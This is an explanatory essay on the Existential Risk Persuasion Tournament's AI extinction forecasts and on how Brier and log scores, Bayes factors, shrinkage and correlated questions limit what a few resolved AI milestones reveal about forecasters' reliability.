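# How much a few correlated AI forecasts reveal about forecasters' reliability

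## The forecasts, the scores and the question they raise

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting contest that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Participants estimated the chance that artificial intelligence, nuclear war, disease or something else would wipe out humanity by 2100. They also forecast dozens of more ordinary outcomes, such as how well AI systems would do on certain tests by a given year.

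Some of the ordinary questions now have answers, and AI progressed faster than the participants expected. The superforecasters, the group with the lower extinction estimates, were further off on AI than the experts were. It's harder than it looks to work out whether their extinction estimates therefore deserve less trust, and how much less.

### The tournament

Williams, in a post written with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the 169 participants. Some summaries swap the two groups' numbers, but 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey, so there can't have been only 80.

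"The experts" here are those who chose to take part in the tournament, and they came from universities, laboratories, think tanks and industry. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which of them were experts and in which subjects. A domain expert was someone with professional knowledge of a question's subject, and the standard was not always high. Of the 14 experts on biological risk, eight were graduate students and one was a professor. About 42% of all the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about existential risk is common. Readers drew attention to that figure in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

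Selection also affected the other group. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the risks weren't real and the experts were wrong. If many others stayed away for the same reason, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general.

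The tournament had four stages. Participants first made their forecasts privately. They then joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Throughout, participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts, and the organisers paid prizes to those whose teammates found their comments most useful.

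Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

Everyone had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction, usually for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions and could answer more. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) gives a total of 59 questions, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives 172, of which 38 had resolved. The larger count presumably treats each date or part of a question separately.

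Paying people for accuracy is easy when a question resolves in two years, and the organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. That doesn't work for questions about 2100, so they also asked participants to predict what superforecasters and experts would say about the long-run risks, and rewarded them for getting that right. However, the extinction figures people usually quote come from a question about what each participant believed, with no money attached.

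### The extinction estimates

Extinction, in the XPT, meant a world population below 5,000. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. These are the median estimates for 2100 that Karger gave in the interview:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
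| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% |

The experts in each row specialize in that row's subject, except in the row for extinction from any cause, which includes all the experts. The 1% and 6% figures are for all causes together, though people sometimes quote them as the figures for AI, as Karger does at one point in the interview.

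The AI experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters'. The gap in percentage points was wider at the start, when the superforecasters' median was 0.5% and the experts' was 6%. The two groups agreed about risks such as asteroids, which have a long natural record. This counts against the idea that experts simply give higher numbers for everything. The groups disagree where there is no such record, most of all about AI.

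None of these figures is very solid. The institute also surveyed members of the public, whose median for AI extinction was 2%, between the medians of the other two groups. When it showed the same people a list of known small probabilities, such as the chance of dying by lightning, and asked again, their median fell to one in 30 million. At the time of Karger's interview, the institute had not yet tried this with superforecasters or experts, who are presumably more used to small numbers. Still, the 0.38% figure is not reliable to two digits.

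### What the superforecasters' record rests on

The term "superforecaster" comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitics. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. After the first year, the project called its best 2% of forecasters superforecasters and put them in teams together.

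Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, found that these people's accuracy stayed high for two further years, over hundreds of questions. That is good evidence of real skill, since people who reached the top of a ranking partly by luck would be expected to fall back towards the average. It isn't evidence that they are a different kind of person, and the essay *Are "superforecasters" a real phenomenon?* points out that some 2% of forecasters will always be in the top 2%. In the XPT, the superforecaster label covered people from the 2015 study and top performers in later short-run tournaments by Good Judgment Inc., the project's commercial successor.

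According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project's questions generally looked more than a month but less than a year ahead, and the organisers picked ones where a reasonable answer would fall between 10% and 90%. A 0.38% estimate of AI extinction by 2100 is outside that experience in both time span and probability.

Another difference, which gets less attention, is that superforecasters earned their IARPA scores partly by reacting well to news, whereas the XPT froze everyone's forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues explain that the IARPA scores were averaged over days as well as questions, and that their team won by moving towards the right answer faster than its rivals.

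The organisers knew before the tournament opened that the method had limits. Months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

### How to score a forecast

A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance isn't necessarily wrong if it happens, because events that deserve a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. She is calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so that about a tenth of the things she puts at 10% come true. Checking this takes many forecasts. Calibrated forecasts can also be unhelpful. Someone who gives every day a 30% chance of rain, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated, but her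 forecasts don't help anyone pick a dry day.

Scoring rules reward forecasters for being both calibrated and informative. The most common is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.1² = 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.9² = 0.81 if it does. The original version of the score, which the IARPA tournament used, adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles both numbers for a yes-or-no question. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports Brier scores of 0.146 for the pooled forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters.

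The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is zero. The same 10% forecast scores ln 0.9, about −0.11, if the event doesn't happen, and ln 0.1, about −2.30, if it does.

Both rules are "proper", which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes an event has a 10% chance of happening and reports a probability r, her expected Brier score is 0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9r², which is smallest when r is 0.1.

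The Brier and log scores treat confident mistakes differently. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.980 and one who gave it 0.1% gets 0.998, which is almost the same. Their log scores are further apart, at −4.6 and −6.9. The log score falls without limit as the forecast approaches 0%, and a forecaster who said 0% gets minus infinity.

Neither rule is much use for testing the extinction estimates. If humanity survives to 2100, the 3% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.0009 and the 0.38% forecast about 0.00001, so both will score very well. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compute the scores. Any test of these forecasters on AI therefore has to use other questions, which is why the near-term ones attract so much interest.

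### From a score to a degree of trust

A score measures how a forecast turned out. Getting from there to a judgment about the forecaster takes Bayes' rule, which in its odds form is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

Suppose someone thinks the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of a forecaster being sound about AI, meaning that events she gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. The rival hypothesis is that she runs low, and such events happen 30% of the time. She gives an AI milestone a 10% chance, and AI reaches it. That was three times as probable if she runs low, so the odds drop to 4 to 3, and confidence in her falls from 80% to about 57%. Had AI missed the milestone, the odds would have risen only to about 5 to 1, because both hypotheses made a miss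 likely.

How strongly the surprise counts against her depends on the rival hypothesis. If that hypothesis is that her 10% events happen 15% of the time, the Bayes factor is 1.5 and the same surprise is only weak evidence that she's unreliable. To conclude from the surprise that she's unreliable, one first has to specify how often an unreliable forecaster's 10% events would happen.

Suppose it happens four times. Multiplying the factors gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, so the odds fall to 4 to 81 and confidence in her drops below 5%. But multiplying is valid only if each result is independent evidence. If one development caused all four, the last three were not very surprising after the first, and the right factor could be much closer to 3 than to 81.

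AI beat expectations on four resolved questions in the XPT, and superforecasters had given those outcomes an average probability of just under 10%. Some people conclude that forecasters who were so wrong about AI over three years should be trusted somewhat less about AI over eighty. That view is plausible, and one of the tournament's stated aims was to find out whether short-run accuracy and long-run forecasts are linked. Others answer that the four results mostly reflect a single surprise, how fast language models improved, and so show little. Still others think that near-term accuracy has no bearing on century-long risks, however many questions there are. Karger leaned this way before the results came in. He called it "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of answers to settle who was right, because the short-run questions track narrow indicators, while the long-run risk depends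 on how AI, regulation and society develop together over decades. After the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute judged that short-run accuracy had so far provided only limited evidence about whose long-run estimates to trust.

Whether more resolved questions would help depends on which of these objections is right. If the problem is that four linked questions provide little evidence, more varied questions will fix it, and the next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. If skill at predicting test scores doesn't transfer to predicting extinction, adding more test scores won't help.

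### Learning about the forecaster and learning about AI

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. This was evidence about AI whether or not anyone had forecast it, and it may have made some people more worried about extinction. Whether it should also make people trust the superforecasters' other probabilities less depends on what the superforecasters had said beforehand. Arguments about the XPT often confuse these two updates.

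Either belief can change without the other. If a forecaster had given the gold medal a 60% chance, the result wouldn't count against her, but it would still be news about AI. Losing faith in a forecaster makes her number weaker evidence, but doesn't by itself mean that the risk is higher than she said. What replaces her number depends on what else one knows, and it needn't be the experts' 3%. Karger warned against assuming that the truth must lie between the two groups' estimates, since both could be too high or both too low.

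The 0.38% figure reflects what superforecasters believed in October 2022. A good forecaster who has since seen AI advance faster than she expected may well have revised her estimate, so someone could trust the superforecasters as much as before and still think that 0.38% is out of date.

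## Theory: what independent questions reveal about skill

This section assumes that forecasting questions are independent, so that a surprise on one gives no reason to expect a surprise on another. The XPT's AI questions weren't independent, but independent questions are easier to analyse, and they give a rough upper limit on how much four results, or 38, could reveal about a forecaster.

### One question, two forecasters

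Forecaster A gives an event a 10% chance and forecaster B gives it 25%. If the event happens, B gave it 2.5 times as much probability as A did, so the Bayes factor is 2.5 in B's favour. If it doesn't happen, the Bayes factor is 1.2 in A's favour, because A gave that outcome 90% and B gave it 75%. Five non-events like this almost exactly cancel one event, because 1.2⁵ is 2.49.

The factors multiply across independent questions, so their logarithms add. The logarithm of each factor is the difference between the two forecasters' log scores on that question. Adding log scores therefore amounts to using Bayes' rule to decide whose probabilities are right. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, points out that the log score is the only score that gives independent events the same total whether one scores them together or separately.

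If A is right and such events happen 10% of the time, it takes about 41 questions on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in A's favour. If B is right, it takes about 32 to reach the same odds in B's favour. A and B disagree a lot, and it takes many more questions to compare forecasters whose estimates are closer. The comparison shows only which of the two is nearer the truth. If such events happen about 17% of the time, the odds favour neither forecaster on average, although both are wrong.

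### Luck and skill in the Brier score

MacKay splits the Brier score for a single question into parts. Write p for the true probability, q for the forecast and X for the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Then:

(X − q)² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)² + (1 − 2q)(X − p)

The term p(1 − p) is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the true probability. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for a forecast that differs from the true probability. The last term is luck, which averages to zero over many questions.

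If an event has a true probability of 50% and a forecaster says 60%, her penalty is 0.1², or 0.01, while luck moves her score by 0.1 in either direction, ten times as much. The effect of luck on her average score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so after 100 questions it's typically about 0.01, the same size as the penalty. MacKay calculates that this forecaster, who is always 10 points off, has about a 16% chance over 100 questions, and about a 2% chance over 400, of beating an imaginary rival who knows every true probability. Over four questions, she wins if at least three outcomes fall on the side she leaned towards, which happens 31% of the time.

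The penalty is so small because it's the square of the error. An error of 10 percentage points gives a penalty of 0.01, and an error of three points gives 0.0009.

In real contests, no rival knows the true probabilities, so one has to compare forecasters with each other. The unavoidable uncertainty is the same for everyone who answers the same questions, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, stress that this lets one estimate relative accuracy without knowing any true probabilities. Absolute accuracy is much harder to estimate, since a poor average score could come from a poor forecaster or from hard questions.

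MacKay also gives a limit on how far luck can separate two forecasters. If their probabilities typically differ by δ (the root-mean-square difference), the standard deviation of the gap between their average Brier scores over N questions is at most:

δ / √N

If two people's forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, the gap between their average scores due to luck is typically 0.01 over 100 questions, so a gap of more than 0.02 is hard to put down to luck. Over four questions, the gap would have to be more than 0.1.

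Contests often end with much smaller margins. MacKay won a mathematics department's forecasting tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002. The runner-up had copied bookmakers' odds. MacKay concludes that the win was probably luck.

### Picking the best forecaster from a crowd

*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulates tournaments of 100 questions with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. On each question, a contestant's forecast misses the true probability by a fixed amount, up or down at random. With only two contestants, the more accurate one usually wins, as expected. A contestant who is off by 10 percentage points beats one who is off by 15 about 78% of the time, and one who is off by 20 about 92% of the time.

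Aldous then entered 300 contestants, with errors running evenly from zero to 30 points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won. Near-perfect forecasters give almost the same forecasts, so they get almost the same score. The many contestants who are off by about 10 points miss in different directions, and a few happen to miss towards the outcomes that occur. When Aldous raised everyone's errors, the better forecasters began to win more often than the worse ones, but the winner was still less likely to be one of the very best than one might expect.

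The model assumes that contestants' errors are independent, which Aldous considers its more serious flaw. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to err in the same direction. If everyone overestimates, for instance, the most accurate contestant has a comparatively good chance of winning.

This matters for the superforecaster label, which rested on a season's ranking. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) report in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* that each season lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions. Even so, some forecasters who finished in the top 2% must have been lucky.

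Short contests reveal even less about skill. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a perfect predictor playing against 30 others over five questions. The perfect predictor finished in the top three about 13% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. In another of their simulations, with ten yes-or-no questions, the players who reached the top five most often were skilled forecasters who gambled by answering 0% or 100% on the question closest to 50%.

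The log score has the same problem. In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a staff member at the forecasting platform Metaculus simulated a perfect forecaster against noisy ones. Over 50 questions, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 points on average beat the perfect one 24% of the time, and one with twice as much noise did so 8% of the time. Even with 100 questions, a standard significance test detected a fairly large difference less than half the time. When a reader asked whether a difference that 100 questions can't reveal is worth caring about, the staff member replied that being consistently off by 10 points does matter. That seems right, since an error of that size could easily change a decision.

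Estimates of how many questions it takes to identify forecasting skill vary widely. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, says it takes around 100 to tell consistent accuracy from lucky guesses. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* says it takes 1,000 or more hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one. Both can be right, because the number depends on the size of the skill gap. A theorem in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) shows that the number of questions needed to pick someone within ε of the best of n forecasters is at least proportional to log(n)/ε². Detecting a gap a third as large therefore takes about nine times as many questions, while doubling the number of forecasters adds few.

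### Skill as a hidden quantity

So far the only evidence about a forecaster has been her score. Usually one also knows something about her beforehand, and Bayes' rule can combine that knowledge with her score. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, borrow an idea from psychological testing and treat a person's observed score as true skill, which can only be estimated, plus an error.

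Let T be the spread (standard deviation) of skill among the people she might resemble, and S the noise that luck adds to her score on each question. If skill and noise both follow bell curves, the best estimate of her skill lies between what one expected beforehand and the average score she got on n questions. The weight on her score is:

nT² / (nT² + S²)

The prior expectation gets the rest. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls extreme scores back towards the prior.

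As an illustration, suppose that T is 0.02 and S is 0.2, in units of the Brier score relative to other forecasters. By MacKay's formula, S = 0.2 is roughly the noise to expect when her probabilities typically differ from other people's by 20 points. T = 0.02 is about the difference in penalty between being off by 10 points and being off by 17. With these values, the weight on the data simplifies to n/(n + 100):

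| Independent questions | Weight on the data if S/T = 10 | Weight on the data if S/T = 2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 36% |
| 38 | 28% | 84% |
| 100 | 50% | 93% |
| 400 | 80% | 98% |

The last column is based on data from real forecasters. If people answer two similar sets of n questions, the correlation between their scores on the two sets should equal the weight in the formula. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite a correlation of 0.75 among 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters, with about 21 questions per set. This implies that S is about 2.7 times T and that the data should get half the weight after only seven questions.

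Himmelstein and colleagues found a lower correlation in a later tournament, 0.36 between the first 94 questions and the last 94. But participants answered only 14 of the 188 questions on average, so this result also suggests giving the data half the weight fairly soon, after roughly 12 questions.

A weight of 4% is probably too low, but 36% is likely too high for the superforecasters in the XPT. The figures above come from volunteers who varied widely in ability and effort, so T was large. Superforecasters were selected for accuracy and should differ less from one another. If their T is half that of the volunteers, the weight on four questions falls from 36% to 12%. Also, part of what carried over from one set of questions to the other was diligence in updating, which couldn't improve scores in the XPT because its forecasts were frozen.

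### A prior for people with records on other subjects

The superforecasters had long track records before the XPT, mostly on geopolitics. How well those records predict their skill on AI questions depends on how strongly forecasting skill in the two areas is correlated.

In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, as tabulated by Atanasov and Himmelstein, the correlation between experts' calibration inside and outside their specialty was 0.39. For discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen, it was 0.31.

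Suppose that the correlation between skill on geopolitics and skill on AI is 0.39, and that skill varies equally on both. A forecaster whose very long record shows that she is better than average on geopolitics would then, on average, keep 39% of that lead on AI. But T, the spread of her possible skill on AI, would shrink by only 8%. Her record therefore gives good reason to expect her to be better than average on AI, but leaves almost as much uncertainty about her skill there. The true correlation is presumably higher than 0.39, because noise in both scores lowers the measured correlation. Even a correlation of 0.8 would shrink T by only 40%.

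Suppose a superforecaster's average Brier score on geopolitics is 0.04 better than that of other forecasters. With a correlation of 0.39, her expected lead on AI questions is about 0.016. She then gives 10% to four independent AI events to which the others give 20%, and all four happen. Her score on them is 0.17 worse than theirs. With T = 0.02 and S = 0.2, her expected lead on future AI questions drops from 0.016 to about 0.010. It disappears if the data should get a weight of more than about 8%, and that weight depends on the ratio of noise to skill, which is known only roughly.

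The Brier score makes the drop of 0.006 look less important than it is, because a forecaster who says 10% when the right figure is 20% loses only 0.01 per question on average. Comparing the probabilities directly gives a Bayes factor of 2⁴, or 16, in favor of 20%, since each of the four events was twice as likely if 20% was right. Someone who had thought there was a 10% chance that 20% was right, and a 90% chance that 10% was right, should now raise the first chance to 64%. A good record on elections and wars does little to rule out that a forecaster's probabilities for AI are too low, since the error could be limited to AI questions.

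Most domain experts have no comparable record of scored forecasts. Other information can partly substitute for one. Himmelstein and colleagues found that tests of reasoning helped predict accuracy at first, and that past performance became the better predictor as results accumulated. But the prior for an expert without a record should usually be wider, which makes T larger. The same few results should then change one's opinion of the expert more than of the superforecaster.

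### When one rare event outweighs a hundred routine questions

All this assumes that the questions count about equally, but under the log score they don't when some probabilities are tiny. Suppose A gives an event a 0.1% chance, B gives it 2%, and it happens. The Bayes factor is 20 in B's favour. If it doesn't happen, the factor is only about 1.02 in A's favour, so A needs roughly 156 non-events to offset one event.

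The same event can also outweigh a good record on ordinary questions. If A knows the true probability on a series of even-chance questions and B is always 10 points off, A gains an average of 0.02 in log score over B per question. A loses 3.0 on the rare event, which cancels the gains from about 147 of these questions. Under the Brier score, the event cancels the gains from fewer than four.

The Brier score penalizes a given error equally whether the true probability is 1% or 50%. The log score, as MacKay shows, penalizes small errors in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is about 25 times as much at 1% as at 50%. Which score is better depends on what the forecasts are for. The twentyfold difference between 0.1% and 2% hardly matters if the event is minor, but it matters a great deal if the event is a disaster. Aldous and Bruss explicitly exclude unlikely events with large consequences because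 squared error is the wrong measure for them.

MacKay describes a scoring rule for events such as earthquakes. The forecaster gives up a share of her pay equal to the probability she states, and if an earthquake happens, she also loses the natural logarithm of one over that probability. Raising her forecast from one in a million to one in ten would cost her almost a tenth of her pay in every period without an earthquake, but if one happened, her additional loss would be 2.3 units instead of 13.8.

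The log score's sensitivity to rare events makes it vulnerable to flawed questions. FutureSearch notes that even Metaculus, which curates its questions professionally, has to annul about 8% of them because of ambiguity or other problems. Suppose there's a 1% chance that a question resolves "yes" through some quirk of wording, whatever happens. A "yes" then has a probability of about 1.1% on A's view and 3% on B's, so the Bayes factor falls from 20 to 2.7.

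## Theory: correlated questions and effective sample size

If several questions depend on the same development, a forecaster who misjudges it gets all of them wrong. Calculations that assume the questions are independent then overstate how much her results reveal about her reliability. A simple model gives the size of the overstatement.

### A model of a common surprise

Suppose a forecaster answers n questions about AI progress. Her error on question i is the outcome minus her forecast, and it has two parts:

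eᵢ = c + uᵢ

The common surprise, c, is the same for every question. If AI advances faster than expected, c is positive. The private term, uᵢ, covers whatever affects only question i, such as whether a laboratory entered a particular competition. The private terms are independent of one another and of c.

Assume for now that the forecaster is sound, so that both terms average zero over all the ways events could have gone. Write V for the variance of a single error. The correlation r between her errors on any two questions is the common surprise's share of that variance:

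r = variance of c / V

Averaging n errors makes the private terms partly cancel, so their contribution to the variance shrinks from (1 − r)V to (1 − r)V/n. The common surprise contributes rV however many questions there are, because the average of n copies of a number is that number. Adding the two gives:

variance of the average error = rV + (1 − r)V/n = (V/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

For independent questions, the variance would be V/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would give the same variance as the correlated ones:

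effective sample size = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

| Correlation r | 4 questions | 10 questions | 100 questions | Upper limit, 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.08 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.11 | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Four questions are equivalent to 1.6 independent questions if r is 0.5, and to about 1.3 if r is 0.7. As n grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

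Correlation between questions reduces how much weight a forecaster's results deserve relative to prior beliefs about their skill. If the spread of luck on one question is 2.7 times the spread of skill, results on four independent questions deserve a weight of 36%. If the correlation r is 0.5, the weight falls to 18%, and adding more questions that share the same common surprise can't raise it above about 22%.

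The model so far treats everything the errors share as luck. But a forecaster who habitually underrates AI also makes an error that is the same on every question. Call this bias b:

eᵢ = b + c + uᵢ

To judge the forecaster, we need to know b. Within one tournament, b and c each take a single value, so we can estimate only their sum from the results. Adding questions makes that estimate more precise, but separating b from c requires another tournament with a new value of c.

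### Where the formula comes from

The same problem arises in surveys. Interviewers save on travel by visiting several households in the same area, but neighbours tend to resemble each other, so an extra interview there adds less information than one elsewhere. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, credit Leslie Kish (1965) with the term "design effect" for the factor by which this increases variance. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

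*Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish, Groves and Krotki, 1975) gives an example with 50 interviews per area and a correlation of 0.10 between interviews in the same area. The design effect is 5.9, so 1,000 interviews provide about as much information as 170 independent ones. In the foreword, Maurice Kendall derives the design effect formula from the variance of a sum, using the average correlation. The formula therefore applies even if some questions in a tournament are more correlated than others.

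Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, applied the idea to expert advice. They showed that a set of dependent sources gives only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on precision "tend to be remarkably low". If every pair of experts is equally correlated, the same formula gives the equivalent number of independent experts, with experts in place of questions. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, tried to explain why an extra correlated expert usually adds so little.

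Researchers now use the formula in tests of AI systems, because many benchmarks contain near-copies of the same problem. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, with a correlation near 0.9 among them. Its thousands of questions are therefore equivalent to about 130 independent ones. Accounting for this correlation increases the margin of error on a model's score from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, which is too wide to separate the three leading models.

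### Why the probabilities can't be multiplied

Suppose each of four AI milestones has a 10% chance. Multiplying gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that AI reaches all four. This is correct only if reaching one leaves the chances of the others unchanged. The general rule is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If fast progress in language models is what brought about A, the chance of B given A is much higher than 10%.

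Suppose fast progress has a 10% chance, and each milestone has a 73% chance if it happens and a 3% chance otherwise. Each milestone still has a 10% chance overall, since 0.1 × 0.73 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.1, and the correlation between any two is 0.49. But the chance of all four is about 0.1 × 0.73⁴, or 2.8%, which is about 280 times the 0.01% chance if the milestones were independent.

A forecaster with exactly these beliefs would answer 10% four times, and so would one who thought the milestones were independent. But four successes should surprise the second forecaster far more.

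The same mistake produced the Bayes factor of 81 that cut confidence in the forecaster from 80% to below 5%, when the rival hypothesis was that her 10% events happen 30% of the time. Suppose instead that she is right about the 73% and the 3%, and the rival hypothesis is that fast progress had a 39% chance, which also gives each milestone a 30% chance. The Bayes factor is then 3 after one milestone, 3.8 after two and 3.9 after all four, which lowers confidence in her from 80% to 51%.

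Nearly all the evidence comes from the first milestone. Together, the four results show little more than that progress was fast, and fast progress was 3.9 times as probable under the rival hypothesis as under her forecast.

### Scoring a joint forecast

In a fair test, forecasters would give a probability for every combination of outcomes and be scored on the combination that occurred. In this example, her joint log score would be ln 0.028, or about −3.6. Adding her four separate log scores gives −9.2. The two totals would match if the events were independent, as MacKay notes, but here adding the separate scores penalises her four times for the same surprise. If the organisers had asked her again after each milestone, she would have given the second a 54% chance, the third 72% and the fourth 73%.

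Scoring each question separately still rewards honest forecasts, and over many tournaments, most of them without fast progress, the forecaster's average score would reflect her accuracy. But people misread the total from a single tournament when they treat it as the sum of independent trials.

Tournaments rarely collect joint forecasts, mainly because there are too many combinations. A joint forecast on four yes-or-no questions needs 15 probabilities, and one on ten needs 1,023. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a regularly updated test of AI forecasting, asked AI systems to forecast every combination of outcomes for 500 pairs of questions. It didn't put these pairs to people, because expert forecasters' time is expensive.

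Even when someone collects joint forecasts, they may be inconsistent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked language models for the probabilities of related events in stock-market data, then calculated how much profit a bettor could guarantee by betting at those probabilities. They found substantial inconsistency, which grew as the logical relationships between the events became richer.

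A less demanding method would be to ask for the probability of a suspected common cause, and then for the probability of each outcome with and without it. For four questions this takes nine numbers. It works only if the organisers guess the cause in advance, and they can't anticipate every one.

### Many forecasters aren't many witnesses

Correlation between forecasters is different from correlation between questions. Adding forecasters averages out personal quirks, and adding questions averages out luck on particular questions, but neither removes the effect of a surprise that affects every forecaster on every question.

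People's forecasts are often highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, describe 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine whose forecasts of its advertising pages had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies they cite found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports. If the *Time* staff's errors had a correlation of 0.60, the 13 would count as about 1.6 independent forecasters. That number is probably too low, because the study correlated their estimates rather than their errors, and good judges' estimates agree partly because they all track the truth.

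Experts' errors are correlated because they have similar training, see the same data and read each other's work. Discussion in teams, as in the XPT, increases the correlation. If nearly all of the 89 superforecasters underestimated the same milestone, their errors are much closer to one piece of evidence than to 89. They made their first forecasts privately, before their teams could influence them, but they had still all read the same news about AI.

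*On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) finds that the gains from averaging professional economic forecasters diminish sharply as more are added. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), which used 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament, the best teams of AI forecasters had accurate members whose errors were not strongly correlated.

Brier scores in a forecasting tournament can depend far more on the questions than on the forecasters. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in seven AI models' Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. Seven models are too few to estimate the model's share precisely, but the gap between the two figures is large.

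This is a reason to be careful with significance tests that treat each person as an observation. With enough participants, such a test could give strong evidence that superforecasters and experts answer the same four AI questions differently, including those who weren't in the study. It wouldn't show that the difference in accuracy would persist on questions that depended on something else.

### When a shared surprise cancels

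Comparing two groups on the same questions may seem to solve the problem, since the same surprise hit both. The unavoidable uncertainty in each question does cancel, but luck doesn't. If the groups' forecasts are a and b and the outcome is X, the gap between their Brier scores is:

(X − a)² − (X − b)² = (b − a)(2X − a − b)

If a and b are equal, the gap is zero whatever the outcome. Otherwise, the outcome shifts the gap by 2(b − a), so the more the groups disagreed, the more the comparison depends on whether the event happens.

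Because the four milestones are correlated, a single development largely decides which group scores better. Suppose group A gives each milestone a 10% chance and group B gives each 20%. B's average score is better by 0.17 if AI reaches all four, and A's is better by 0.03 if it reaches none.

If both groups agree that each milestone has a 73% chance with fast progress and 3% without it, B must think fast progress has a 24% chance, compared with A's 10%. The Bayes factor in B's favour after four successes is then about 2.4. Someone who initially gave B's figures a 10% chance of being right, and A's 90%, should raise the chance for B's to 21%. Treating the milestones as independent would raise it to 64%.

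The effects of a surprise can also cancel across questions. If A gave lower probabilities than B on two of the four milestones and higher probabilities on the other two, by similar amounts, faster progress would help and hurt A about equally. But if A gave lower probabilities on all four, faster progress would hurt A on every one.

MacKay's limit on how far luck can separate two forecasters, δ/√N, assumes that the questions are independent. If two forecasters always differ by 10 percentage points in the same direction, a correlation r of 0.5 between questions raises the limit over 100 questions from 0.01 to 0.071. A gap would then have to exceed about 0.14, rather than 0.02, before luck became an unlikely explanation. Adding questions hardly helps, because the limit never falls below δ√r, which is also about 0.071.

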